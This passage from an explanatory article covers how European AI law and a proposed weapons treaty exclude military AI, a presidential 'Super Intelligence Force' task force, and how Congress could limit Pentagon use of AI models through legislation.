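The word "exclusively" matters because so much of the technology has both civilian and military uses. The act does not apply to face recognition developed only for an army, but it does apply if a police force later uses the same system to find burglars. A company that sells a general model to the public must meet the act's requirements for such models, for example on documentation, even if an army is among its customers. But the act does not regulate what the army does with the model.

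The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights also excludes national defence. Decision-support software such as Maven can therefore fall outside both Europe's main AI laws and the proposed treaty on autonomous weapons. The laws of war still apply to any resulting attack, but they do not require companies to test the software or armies to publish its error rate.

### The Super Intelligence Force

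On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Despite its name, it is not a branch of the armed forces. It could help agencies settle disagreements, for instance if the Commerce Department wanted to license a chip sale that the Pentagon opposed.

A presidential task force cannot make law. The government would still need a statute such as the Defense Production Act to force a company to drop its restrictions, and a court could review how the government used that power. Trump could limit the Pentagon's own use of AI with an order, but he or a later president could withdraw it.

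Congress could set limits that last longer. A contract for "any lawful use" allows only legal uses, so if Congress banned the mass surveillance that worried Amodei, the ban would apply to every model the Pentagon bought. It would also apply to open models, which have no supplier that could object.
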